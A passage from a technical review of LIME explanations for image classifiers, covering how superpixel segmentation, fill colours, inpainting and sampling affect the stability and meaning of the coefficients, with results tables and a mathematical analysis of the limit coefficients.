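where f̄ is the weighted average of the black-box model's outputs. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that judge the authenticity of images, makes the point that coefficients from a poorly fitting surrogate cannot count as explanations.

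The other two measures, deletion and insertion, test the ranking of regions against the black-box model. Deletion starts with the original page and hides the regions one by one, from highest-ranked to lowest. Insertion starts with all regions hidden and restores them in the same order. Both scores are the area under the curve of the model's output, which amounts to its average over the series. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are best.

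Either score can mislead on its own. If the network gives a low probability to any page with large black patches, even a random ranking will get a good deletion score. Pihlgren and Främling point out that the two scores also rank explanation methods inconsistently when the fill changes. They consider the difference between the scores, which is the symmetric relevance gain from their own tests, more reliable. A random ranking again scores about zero. The last column of the table gives this difference, calculated from Telnoff and colleagues' average scores.

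| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
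| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

(The paper's text gives the plain grid a deletion score of 0.389, but its table of results has 0.126.)

Quickshift, LIME's default, did very badly on these pages. Its insertion and deletion scores were almost the same, so its ranking was hardly better than a random one, although its deletion score looks good. Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores. The plain grid had the second-best difference between the two scores and the most stable rankings.

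A linear model with many coefficients can partly fit random variation, which raises R² without improving the explanation. With 300 regions and 1,000 samples, for example, an unpenalised fit to pure noise would have an R² of about 0.3. This may be why R² rises slightly from the 10 × 10 grid to the 30 × 10 grid even though the rankings become less stable, and perhaps also why quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC.

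Adding the rest of the page to the text boxes as a single region lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359, so the ranking did worse than a random one would. Yet this setup had the highest R² in the table, and its rankings were fairly stable. A high R² and stable rankings therefore don't guarantee that the regions are in the right order.

The text boxes are identical with and without the extra region, so their high scores without it must depend partly on leaving the background unchanged. When the text boxes are the only components, the paper around them presumably stays visible in every sample, so the network always receives something that looks like a page. With the extra region, LIME sometimes blacks out everything except the text.

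### Why fewer regions give more stable explanations

The number of regions seems to explain the stability results better than their meaning does. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the stability of their document-based regions largely to how well they fit the structure of the page, but the plain grid, which has only 16 regions, was more stable than the text boxes even though it cuts through words and tables. Stability also fell with finer grids, which supports this explanation because the text boxes stayed the same throughout. Telnoff and colleagues found the same decline when they plotted stability against the number of regions for individual images, and they mention the lower number of regions as a contributing factor.

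The tests of DSEG-LIME support this explanation. When Knab and colleagues had all the algorithms produce about 21 regions, the coefficients varied almost equally between runs, whether the regions followed objects or colours. In another test, on 50 images, they did not match the number of regions, and quickshift produced many more than SAM. On average, the coefficients of 31.3 quickshift regions changed sign during the computation, compared with 2.6 for SAM.

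A simple model shows why the number matters so much. Suppose the true coefficients of the regions have variance V, and random sampling adds an error with variance E to each coefficient in each run. The expected correlation between two runs is then

V / (V + E).

If each region is equally likely to be on or off and all samples count equally, E is roughly 4s²/n, where n is the number of samples and s² is the variance in the outputs that the surrogate does not explain. The number of regions hardly affects E when n is much larger, but it does affect V. If each region is divided into four parts that share its effect equally, every coefficient shrinks to a quarter of its size and V falls to a sixteenth of its value.

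At a correlation of 0.975, V is 39 times E. After the division into four, V is only 2.4 times E, and the correlation drops to 0.71. LIME would need 16 times as many samples to get back to 0.975. Real images will not match these figures precisely, since the effects of neighbouring regions rarely add up exactly.

With many regions, the perturbed samples also become too similar to one another, as Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*. When each of d regions has an even chance of being on, the share that is off averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√d. That is 7 percentage points for 50 regions and 3.5 for 200. If the model no longer recognises the object when half the image is hidden, nearly all its outputs are close to zero, and the surrogate has little variation to learn from.

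Rashid and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of a hyena, which they divided into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels. As the number of superpixels grew, the coefficients became smaller and more uniform, until no part of the image stood out. They then changed the sampling so that each sample had its own probability, drawn between 0 and 1, of keeping each region. Some samples were therefore nearly complete and others nearly empty. They adjusted the proximity weights to compensate. With these changes, the explanations highlighted roughly the same part of the photograph for all four segmentations. The new sampling is closer to that of the 2016 paper.

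In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) derived a number of samples that is sufficient for a stable explanation. For a given bandwidth and accuracy, this number grows at least as fast as d⁹ × 2⁸ᵈ, where d is the number of regions, so each additional region multiplies it by more than 256. The number is far too high to use for planning. For 16 regions, the second factor alone is about 3 × 10³⁸, whereas Telnoff and colleagues got very stable rankings from a 16-region grid with at most 8,000 samples.

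Tan and colleagues tested LIME on 100 photographs divided by quickshift and found that the 20 highest-ranked superpixels differed considerably between runs. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard coefficient between the lists from two runs was only about 0.4. They attribute this to tiny proximity weights, which allow the ridge penalty to dominate the fit and push all coefficients towards zero. Their calculation uses the number of regions that are off as the squared distance. With cosine distance, LIME's documented default for images, a sample with half its regions off has a weight of about 0.5, however many regions there are. Tiny weights should therefore be much less of a problem with the documented defaults.

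The shape of the regions still matters. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments, SLIC ranked parts of an image more accurately than a grid with the same number of regions. Shape also affects which faults an explanation can expose, as a second test on documents illustrates.

### An identification code that superpixels hid

Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry a printed identification code that differs between categories. A network can classify a page from this code alone. According to research that Telnoff and colleagues cite, such codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions, and standard LIME explanations failed to reveal the reliance on them.

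Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents by hand. With text boxes as components, LIME ranked the identification code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, a region containing the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so someone who looked only at the top few superpixels would have missed it.

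The code is small, so SLIC usually merges it with the surrounding paper. In one of the published examples, SLIC instead split the code across several superpixels, each of which got only part of the credit. A text box fits the code closely, so hiding it removes the code and almost nothing else.

The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents using the text boxes' results. They did not report how often SLIC ranked a code highly when the text boxes did not. They also did not cover only the code in each case and run the network again, which would have shown directly how much the prediction depended on it. Still, a drop from first place to an average of 39th in two thirds of the cases is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the earlier finding that these codes influence many predictions.

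The plain 4 × 4 grid was not part of this test, but it would probably have done poorly despite its stable rankings, because each region covers a sixteenth of the page and a small code would share its coefficient with everything else in its region. An explanation based only on text boxes would have no component for a stamp that the text-recognition software did not detect, or for a dark margin left by the scanner, even if the network relied on it.

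## What the model is shown when a superpixel is switched off

Most image classifiers expect a colour at every pixel, so LIME paints over each superpixel that is off. Let h be the fill, written as an image of the same size that holds the replacement colours. In the i-th perturbed sample, a pixel p in superpixel j then has the value

xᵢ(p) = zᵢⱼ ξ(p) + (1 − zᵢⱼ) h(p).

Each pixel in a superpixel keeps its original colour when the superpixel is on and takes the fill's colour when it is off. An ideal fill would remove all the information in the superpixel and add none of its own. Every available fill leaves some of the original information or adds new information, and some do both.

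Ribeiro and colleagues filled switched-off superpixels with grey, but the software by default fills each one with its own mean colour. The hide_color setting lets the user pick a fixed colour instead, but its description in the *lime package* documentation is only the word "TODO".

Black and grey fills are easy to confuse because setting pixels to zero can produce either. Many classifiers subtract the average colour of their training images from each input before processing it. Zeros inserted before the subtraction are black, but zeros inserted after it are equivalent to the average colour, which is a mid-grey for the ImageNet photographs, as Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) point out in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*.

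### The region's mean colour

*REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, gives a common reason for filling a superpixel with its mean colour. A black or grey patch may introduce colours that were not in the model's training data, whereas the region's average colour is likely to fit the rest of the image. However, the model may still recognise what the fill was meant to hide.

Sokol and Flach demonstrate this with a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%. They divided it into 11 superpixels and hid all but one. The probability was 15% when the hidden superpixels were black, 56% when each had a different random colour, and still 78% when each had its mean colour. If a linear surrogate matched the model on both the original and the mean-colour version, its coefficients for the ten hidden superpixels would sum to only six percentage points,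 compared with 69 if black were used.

Filling every superpixel with its mean colour turns a photograph into a coarse mosaic. The detail inside each superpixel disappears, but the colour differences between superpixels remain and may be enough to show a pale animal against a dark background. Where superpixel boundaries follow the outline of an object, the mosaic also preserves that outline.

The mosaic gets closer to the original image as the superpixels shrink. For example, a picture's brightness might rise evenly from 0 at the left edge to 100 at the right. If the picture is cut into k vertical strips of equal width, painting each strip in its mean brightness changes a pixel by 25/k on average, which is 5 units with 5 strips and about 0.6 with 40. Painting everything black changes a pixel by 50 on average, however many strips there are. With one superpixel per pixel, the mean-colour fill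 would change nothing.

Sokol and Flach measured this effect on photographs from the ImageNet validation set, using the neural network Inception v3 as the black-box model. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide it into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels. They then hid none of the superpixels, one, two and so on up to all of them, with 100 random patterns at each step. They repeated the procedure with eleven fills:

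- six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink)
- the mean colour of each superpixel
- one random colour for all hidden superpixels, either kept for the whole image or drawn anew for each pattern
- a separate random colour for each hidden superpixel, again either kept or drawn anew.

For each altered image, the squared error is the squared change in the probability of the class the network ranked first on the original. A low error means that the network still recognises the image. In the dog example, the error is 0.48 for black but only 0.004 for mean colours.

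The mean colour had a clearly lower error than the other ten fills, whose errors were similar, and the gap widened as the number of superpixels rose from 5 to 40. Giving each hidden superpixel its own random colour led to a slightly lower error than using a single colour for all of them, presumably because the borders between them stay visible, but Sokol and Flach consider this difference negligible. They recommend against using mean colours in LIME.

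The default segmentation probably makes the problem worse. Quickshift groups pixels of similar colour, so a superpixel tends to resemble its own average colour. As calculated earlier, Quickshift would also divide a flat image of 224 by 224 pixels into about 80 superpixels, twice the largest number in this experiment. Blurred backgrounds, clear skies and plain walls are especially hard to remove, because they look almost the same when filled with their average colour.

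### The husky in the snow

Snow is another nearly uniform surface, which led Sokol and Flach to question the best-known LIME example, the wolf-and-husky classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The students in the 2016 study saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow mislabelled as a wolf, for which the explanation highlighted the snow.

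Sokol and Flach object that the mean colour of a snowy region is off-white, which still looks like snow. The classifier's output would therefore hardly change, and LIME could not measure how much the snow matters. They conclude that this casts doubt on the published explanation.

The objection is correct about mean colours, but it weakens the original result less than its proponents suggest. The 2016 paper describes grey patches, and grey does remove the lightness that this classifier relied on. A fill that leaves snow looking like snow would make the coefficients of the snow superpixels too small, so it cannot easily account for an explanation that highlights the snow. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 other photographs is independent evidence for the explanation.

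The objection matters more for people who use the software today. Someone who repeats the experiment with the default fill might get small coefficients for the snow and wrongly conclude that the classifier looks at the animal.

### What a solid colour adds

Filling every hidden superpixel with the same fixed colour avoids the mosaic, since neighbouring superpixels merge into one blank area when both are off. However, the border between the blank area and the rest of the image stays visible, so hidden superpixels that follow the outline of an object leave its silhouette.

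Agarwal and Nguyen tested how often a classifier still identifies an object after it has been hidden. They used a segmentation network to locate the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then replaced the bird in four ways. Inception v3 classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. It still identified the right species in 26.4% of them when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was grey, 8.9% when an inpainter (a neural network that fills gaps in images with plausible content) replaced it with background, and 4.4% when random noise covered it.

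Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the surroundings, because reeds and water narrow down the likely species even without a bird. Accuracy alone also cannot rank the fills. It was lower with noise than with inpainting, even though noise preserves the bird's silhouette and inpainting does not, perhaps because the noise itself disturbed the network.

Blurring fails for much the same reason as filling with the mean colour, because it leaves information that the model can use to classify the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32.

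Solid patches can also make a model stop recognising objects that are in plain view. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network classified a photograph of a freight car correctly with a probability of 0.83. That probability fell to 0.39 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey superpixels covered the background but left the car visible. LIME would attribute the drop to 0.003 to the loss of the background, although the grey patches may have caused it.

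Such patches can also make an image look a little like something specific, such as a jigsaw puzzle with many irregular pieces missing. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with grey fills on 200 photographs, using 500 perturbed samples for each, and recorded the top class for every sample. About a fifth of the 100,000 samples fell into just three of the 1,000 ImageNet classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom with ragged overlapping caps.

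Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) study this effect, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They tested a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that processes an image by sliding small filters across it, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. The network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions often changed even when the least important squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

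Jain and colleagues found a similar bias when they filled the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel instead of black. Blurring reduced the bias but left some information in the blurred areas. Very large squares also reduced it. The bias remained with superpixels made by SLIC.

Given these results, a large squared error in the Sokol and Flach experiment shows that the network no longer recognises the image, but not why. Black may score well partly because it removes the dog and partly because it makes the image look like a jigsaw puzzle. The similar curves for the ten other fills don't prove that the colour is irrelevant, because they are averages over many classes. A colour could raise the probability of a few classes and lower that of many others without standing out in the average. Sokol and Flach warn that blue,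 for instance, may suggest sky or water.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the fill colour affects LIME's explanations. They explained the same photographs with eight fills, including black and white, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of highest-ranked squares. For the ResNet-50, the lists agreed little more than random lists would. With 196 squares and only 1,000 perturbed samples, each coefficient was a rough estimate, so small changes in the outputs could reorder the list. The colour would probably matter less with a dozen large superpixels.

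They also hid the highest-ranked squares and checked how soon the ResNet-50 changed its prediction. LIME's explanation of that network did no better than an explanation of a different network or a random ranking. The prediction changed about as soon whichever squares were blacked out, so the result is as much evidence against the test as against the explanations. This supports the earlier warning about deletion scores.

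### Filling the gap with plausible content

If unnatural patches distort the model's predictions, one remedy is to replace the hidden region with something natural. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this in LIME-G, a variant that fills the region using DeepFill, an inpainter from 2018, and otherwise leaves LIME unchanged. The fill h in the formula at the start of this section then depends on the whole binary vector, because the inpainter works from the superpixels that are still visible.

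Inpainting gave modest gains over grey. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. The share of failures in this test fell from 28.1% with grey to 26.6% with inpainting. The deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117, and the two versions were about equal on a third measure. Explanations from LIME-G also varied less between random batches of 500 samples, and its advantage was larger with 150 superpixels than with 50.

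DeepFill had learned to complete backgrounds, and it worked well for removing a bird. But when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and hid the background, DeepFill filled the space with feathers and beaks. This matters for LIME because it hides superpixels at random, so many of its samples keep part of the object and lose much of the background.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) returned to the idea in *Inpainting Insights*. They first tested eight simpler fills that need no neural network, such as the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels and the median colour along the edge of the image. For one photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

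LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability) makes two changes to LIME. It fills hidden areas with LaMa, a newer inpainter that can use information from the entire image and handles large gaps better. It also enlarges each hidden superpixel by a few pixels in every direction before inpainting, because Quickshift often leaves a thin rim of an object outside its superpixel, and LaMa is good enough to reconstruct the object from that rim. In one photograph of three rose hips, LaMa used the remaining rim to paint the rose hips back in. When the hidden area extended 8 pixels further, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

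Lindl and colleagues compared three versions of LIME on ImageNet photographs with Inception v3 as the black-box model.

| | LIME, mean colour | LIME-G, DeepFill | LILI, LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (FID) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score, mean | −1.63 | −1.64 to −1.74 | −1.69 to −1.82 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

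The ranges cover enlargements of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a network's internal activations for two sets of images, here 10,000 photographs and five perturbed samples of each. A low value means the activations for the two sets are similar. LaMa's samples were by far the most realistic, while DeepFill's were less realistic than those filled with plain mean colours. FID doesn't measure whether the hidden object is gone, so an inpainter that restored the rose hips perfectly would get an excellent score.

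The saliency score tests the explanation itself. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains all superpixels above a chosen threshold, enlarges this crop to full size and runs the classifier on it. If a is the crop's share of the image area, the score is

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log f(crop),

so a small crop that the model still recognises gets a low, good score. Lindl and colleagues used the best threshold for each image. Because the test needs no fill, it avoids the problem with deletion scores.

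LILI's best result came with an enlargement of 3 pixels. It differed from ordinary LIME's by 0.19, which is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller with the same probability. The improvement is real but limited, and it was measured on only 100 images, whose scores varied widely. The middle half of LIME's scores spanned 1.1. The ranking also depends on the enlargement, since LIME-G at 8 pixels did slightly better than LILI at 5 or 8.

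Agreement between runs is scored from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly ten explanations of each image ranked the ten most influential superpixels. Ordinary LIME was the most stable and LIME-G the least, the opposite of what Agarwal and Nguyen had found. One likely reason is that Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME-G with grey patches, which often pushed every output close to zero, whereas Lindl and colleagues compared it with mean colours.

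Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting reduces stability. First, the fill for a hidden superpixel depends on which others are hidden. If an animal covers two superpixels, the inpainter may restore the missing half from the visible one and remove the animal only when both are hidden. Removing whole objects can be an advantage, but a linear surrogate cannot represent this dependence between superpixels. Second, enlarged superpixels overlap, so hiding one also hides the edges of its neighbours, and its coefficient partly reflects their effect.

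Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle. Twelve seconds on a data-centre graphics processor is about three times as long as ordinary LIME takes, whereas DeepFill on Agarwal and Nguyen's hardware needed 0.2 seconds for a larger image, or more than three minutes for 1,000 samples. Diffusion-based inpainters, which build an image gradually out of noise, produce better pictures than LaMa, but Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because it runs much faster.

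Even when an inpainter fills the hidden area realistically, the content depends on the inpainter, so the explanation reflects the inpainter as well as the black-box model. Some generative models also change parts of the image outside the hidden area, which LIME can undo by copying the original pixels back. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and AI models describe scenes after an inpainter has removed an object. It repeats the experiment with a second inpainter of a quite different design, and its main finding holds for both. LIME users could also try a second inpainter on a few important images.

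### Leaving patches out

Vision transformers can process an image with parts removed, so nothing has to be painted over them. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that describes the square's content and position. The later layers combine information across tokens and can handle any number of them, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for hidden squares. The remaining tokens kept the information about where their squares belonged in the image.

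With this method, the missingness bias almost disappeared. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes after half the squares were removed. It often kept its original prediction, and when it didn't, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its LIME explanations also passed the test that the ResNet-50's had failed. Hiding the squares that LIME ranked highest for the transformer changed its predictions faster than hiding squares from a random ranking or from an explanation of the ResNet-50.

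Part of the improvement comes from the type of network, since a transformer that received black squares also showed much less bias than the ResNet-50. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

Superpixels don't line up with the squares that the tokens represent, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a hidden superpixel touched, which removes slightly too much of the image. Dropping tokens also requires changing how the network runs, so a user who reaches a model through an online service has to paint over the hidden superpixels instead.

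Jain and colleagues retrained convolutional networks with half the squares blacked out. The retrained ResNet-50 worked well on images with black squares, and its LIME explanations became clearly better than random ones. But the retrained network is a different model, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

A newer method corrects the network's outputs and leaves the image and the network unchanged. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a medical classifier that recognised a brain tumour in a scan but switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores s for a partly hidden image with Ws + b. It learns the matrix W and the vector b from many pairs of complete and partly hidden images, so that the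 corrected scores give the class the model chose for the complete image. It works best with a separate correction for each proportion of hidden squares.

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias as the divergence between the model's class frequencies on partly hidden and complete images, where 0 means no shift. In one of their image tests, the divergence was 0.170 with black squares, 0.097 with the dataset's average colour, 0.150 with a transformer modified to ignore hidden squares, and 0.009 with MCal. The transformer's 0.150 suggests that leaving patches out doesn't always help as much as it did for Jain and colleagues. MCal also improved LIME's rankings for the brain scans.

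MCal's training goal is questionable because it rewards restoring the original class even when the hidden squares contained the tumour. A correction that always succeeded would leave LIME with no changes to measure. MCal cannot always succeed, because it only reweights class scores and never processes the image, but it can still remove some of the real effect of hiding the squares along with the bias. It also needs the model's raw scores, which some online services don't provide.

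### Which "off" answers which question

With each fill, LIME compares the original image with a different alternative, so the right fill depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a classifier labels a husky on snow as a wolf, and the user suspects that the snow caused the error.

When LIME fills a superpixel of snow with its mean colour, the snow loses its fine texture but stays white. LIME is then testing whether the texture matters, so a small coefficient doesn't show whether the whiteness does. Filling the superpixel with black tests what happens when something opaque covers the snow. This is useful for a camera whose lens may get dirty, but a large coefficient may come from the black patch rather than the missing snow.

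Inpainting may be the worst choice here. If a single patch of snow is switched off, the inpainter will probably fill it with more snow from the surroundings. Every patch of snow could then get a coefficient near zero, even if the snow determined the prediction. Inpainting is suited to testing whether an object, such as a collar or a person, affects the prediction, because the inpainter can replace the object with background.

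Dropping the tokens for the snow tests what the model predicts from the animal alone. This comes closest to the everyday meaning of "without the snow", but it requires a transformer that the user can modify.

To test whether the classifier would still call the husky a wolf on grass, the user has to replace the background with grass. Sokol and Flach mention covering a region with another object, though they consider this hard to automate. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a related idea to test explanations. It repaints the highest-ranked areas with a diffusion model to look like the classifier's second-choice class, then checks whether the prediction switches to that class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often adds a new object. LIME's default sampling hides more than half of the superpixels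 in nearly half of its samples, so this kind of fill would need sampling that hides fewer superpixels at a time.

Running LIME with two fills can be more informative than searching for a perfect one. If a superpixel has a large coefficient when the fill is black and a small one when the fill is its mean colour, the model is responding either to the superpixel's colour or to the black patch. Repeating the run with a few other solid colours helps to separate the two. If the coefficient stays large with all of them, that suggests the model is responding to the superpixel itself, but if it varies with the fill colour, it depends at least partly on the fill.

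## What the number attached to a superpixel measures

Once the user has chosen the superpixels and the fill, a coefficient depends only on the black-box model and on how LIME draws and weights its samples. For images, the coefficient can differ greatly from the amount by which the output would fall if that superpixel alone were hidden. A blog post in LIME's repository encourages reading coefficients as such drops, using a text example. A classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", two header words have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, and removing both words lowers the probability to about 0.31, as subtracting the coefficients predicts.

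### How LIME draws and weights the samples

LIME's source code switches each superpixel on or off independently with equal probability, except in the first sample, which is always the unaltered image.

The default proximity weight uses the cosine distance between the binary vector and a vector of ones. Garreau and Mardaoui, who analyse the image version of LIME mathematically in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021), write it in terms of t, the share of superpixels that are off:

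π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)).

With the default bandwidth of 0.25, the weights are as follows.

| Share of superpixels off | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

The most extreme samples differ enormously in weight, but LIME almost never draws them. In Garreau and Mardaoui's tests on photographs, quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per image. With that many, about 95% of samples have weights between 0.29 and 0.71.

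Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted fit is equivalent to an unweighted fit in which samples with larger weights are drawn more often. In the equivalent fit, the default weights raise the average share of visible superpixels from 50% to only about 51% with 60 superpixels, and to 57% with 10. The fit therefore describes how the model behaves on images that are about half hidden. With 1,000 samples, the original image has a weight of 1 out of a total of roughly 500, so an error on the original prediction adds little to the surrogate's loss.

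### The limit theorem

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle down as the number of samples grows, and worked out the values they settle on. The theorem takes the superpixels and the fill as given and makes three further assumptions:

- The size of the model's output never exceeds some constant M. For a probability, M is 1.
- LIME switches each superpixel on or off independently, with equal chance.
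- The surrogate comes from weighted least squares without a penalty on large coefficients.

Under these assumptions, there is a fixed set of limit coefficients. For any margin of error ε and any small probability η, LIME's coefficients lie within ε of the limit with probability at least 1 − η, provided that the number of samples n is at least of the order of

max(M, M²) × d⁷ × exp(4/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²,

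where d is the number of superpixels.

The third assumption matters little in practice, because the default ridge penalty hardly changes the coefficients. The required number of samples is a more serious limitation. For 60 superpixels and the default bandwidth, the factors d⁷ and exp(4/ν²) alone multiply to more than 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small. The theorem is useful because it identifies the limit, and their simulations with 1,000 samples came close to that limit for simple models.

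The limit coefficient of superpixel j is

βⱼ = (σ₁ E[π f(x)] + σ₂ E[π zⱼ f(x)] + σ₃ Σₖ E[π zₖ f(x)]) / c,

where E is the average over all random on-off patterns and the sum covers every superpixel except j. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the bandwidth.

It follows that if a model is the sum of two others, its limit coefficients are the sums of theirs, as long as the superpixels and the fill are the same. A classifier's probabilities sum to 1 over all classes, and a constant output has coefficients of zero, so the coefficients of any one superpixel must sum to zero over all classes. A superpixel with a positive coefficient for "husky" must therefore have a negative coefficient for at least one other class, even if it contains no evidence about the other classes.

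### On minus off

The formula becomes much simpler when the bandwidth is large. All proximity weights then approach 1, c approaches 1/4, and σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ approach −1/2, 1 and 0. What remains is

βⱼ = 2 (E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x)]).

Superpixel j is on in half of the samples, so the overall average E[f(x)] lies midway between the average with j on and the average with j off. Twice the distance from the midpoint to one end is the whole distance, which gives

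βⱼ = E[f(x) | zⱼ = 1] − E[f(x) | zⱼ = 0].

A coefficient is thus the model's average output with the superpixel on, minus its average output with the superpixel off. This difference is also a good approximation to what the software calculates when there are many superpixels, because the default weights are then nearly equal.

Both averages are over samples in which about half of the other superpixels are hidden too. The coefficient therefore measures how much the superpixel contributes to the output when much of the rest of the image is hidden. This can be quite different from how much the output would fall if only this superpixel were hidden.

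The formula may also explain why LIME, PDA and RISE scored so similarly in Pihlgren and Främling's experiments. If every superpixel is equally likely to be on or off and all samples count equally, the three calculations should rank the superpixels in the same order given enough samples.

### Linear models

Suppose the black-box model is itself linear, so that it multiplies the value of each pixel p by a fixed number λ(p) and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the limit coefficient of superpixel j is then

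βⱼ = Σ λ(p) (ξ(p) − h(p)),

where the sum covers the pixels in the superpixel, ξ(p) is the original value and h(p) is the fill. This is exactly how much the output falls when the superpixel is hidden. It holds for every bandwidth, because in a linear model the effect of one superpixel doesn't depend on the others.

Even for a linear model, a coefficient depends on the image as well as the model. Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formula on an image of a handwritten digit, filling hidden superpixels with black and using a linear model whose λ values grew towards the lower right corner. One superpixel in that corner got a coefficient of zero despite its high λ values, because its pixels were already black and hiding them changed nothing.

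LIME's default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, can cancel a coefficient in the same way. If a superpixel has four pixels of brightness 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and λ is 0.1 for each, a black fill gives a coefficient of 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36. With the default fill, the pixels differ from the mean of 0.9 by −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, so the coefficient is zero. The default fill always gives a coefficient of zero for a linear model that responds only to a superpixel's overall brightness.

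### Shape detectors

Recognising an object depends on interactions between pixels, which linear models lack. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore also studied a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, hiding any part of the shape makes the detector output 0.

If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, which is the ideal result. If the shape extends over m superpixels and the bandwidth is large, each of them gets about

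1 / 2^(m − 1).

If the shape is split across two superpixels, each gets 0.5. With three, each gets 0.25, and with four, 0.125. The sizes of the parts make no difference. If 99 pixels of the shape are in one superpixel and a single pixel is in the next, both get 0.5, because losing that one pixel stops the detection just as losing the other 99 does. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the pattern by running LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples and the default penalty.

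They describe the result as credit shared evenly between the relevant superpixels, which is correct for two. With more than two, the total also shrinks. The combined coefficient is 0.75 for three superpixels, 0.5 for four and about 0.06 for eight, although the shape completely determines the output in every case.

### A dog's head in pieces

In an invented example, a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, plus 0.6 if the dog's head is visible, so the original photograph gets 0.7. LIME weights all samples equally.

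When the head is a single superpixel, the average output is 0.7 with the head on and 0.1 with it off. The coefficient is correctly 0.6, the difference between the two averages.

Now suppose the segmentation cuts the head into two pieces, and either piece is enough for the model to recognise the dog. With the first piece on, the output is always 0.7. With it off, the second piece is visible half the time, so the average is 0.4. The coefficient of each piece is therefore 0.3. If the model needs both pieces instead, the average is 0.4 with the first piece on, because the second is missing half the time, and 0.1 with it off. The coefficient is again 0.3.

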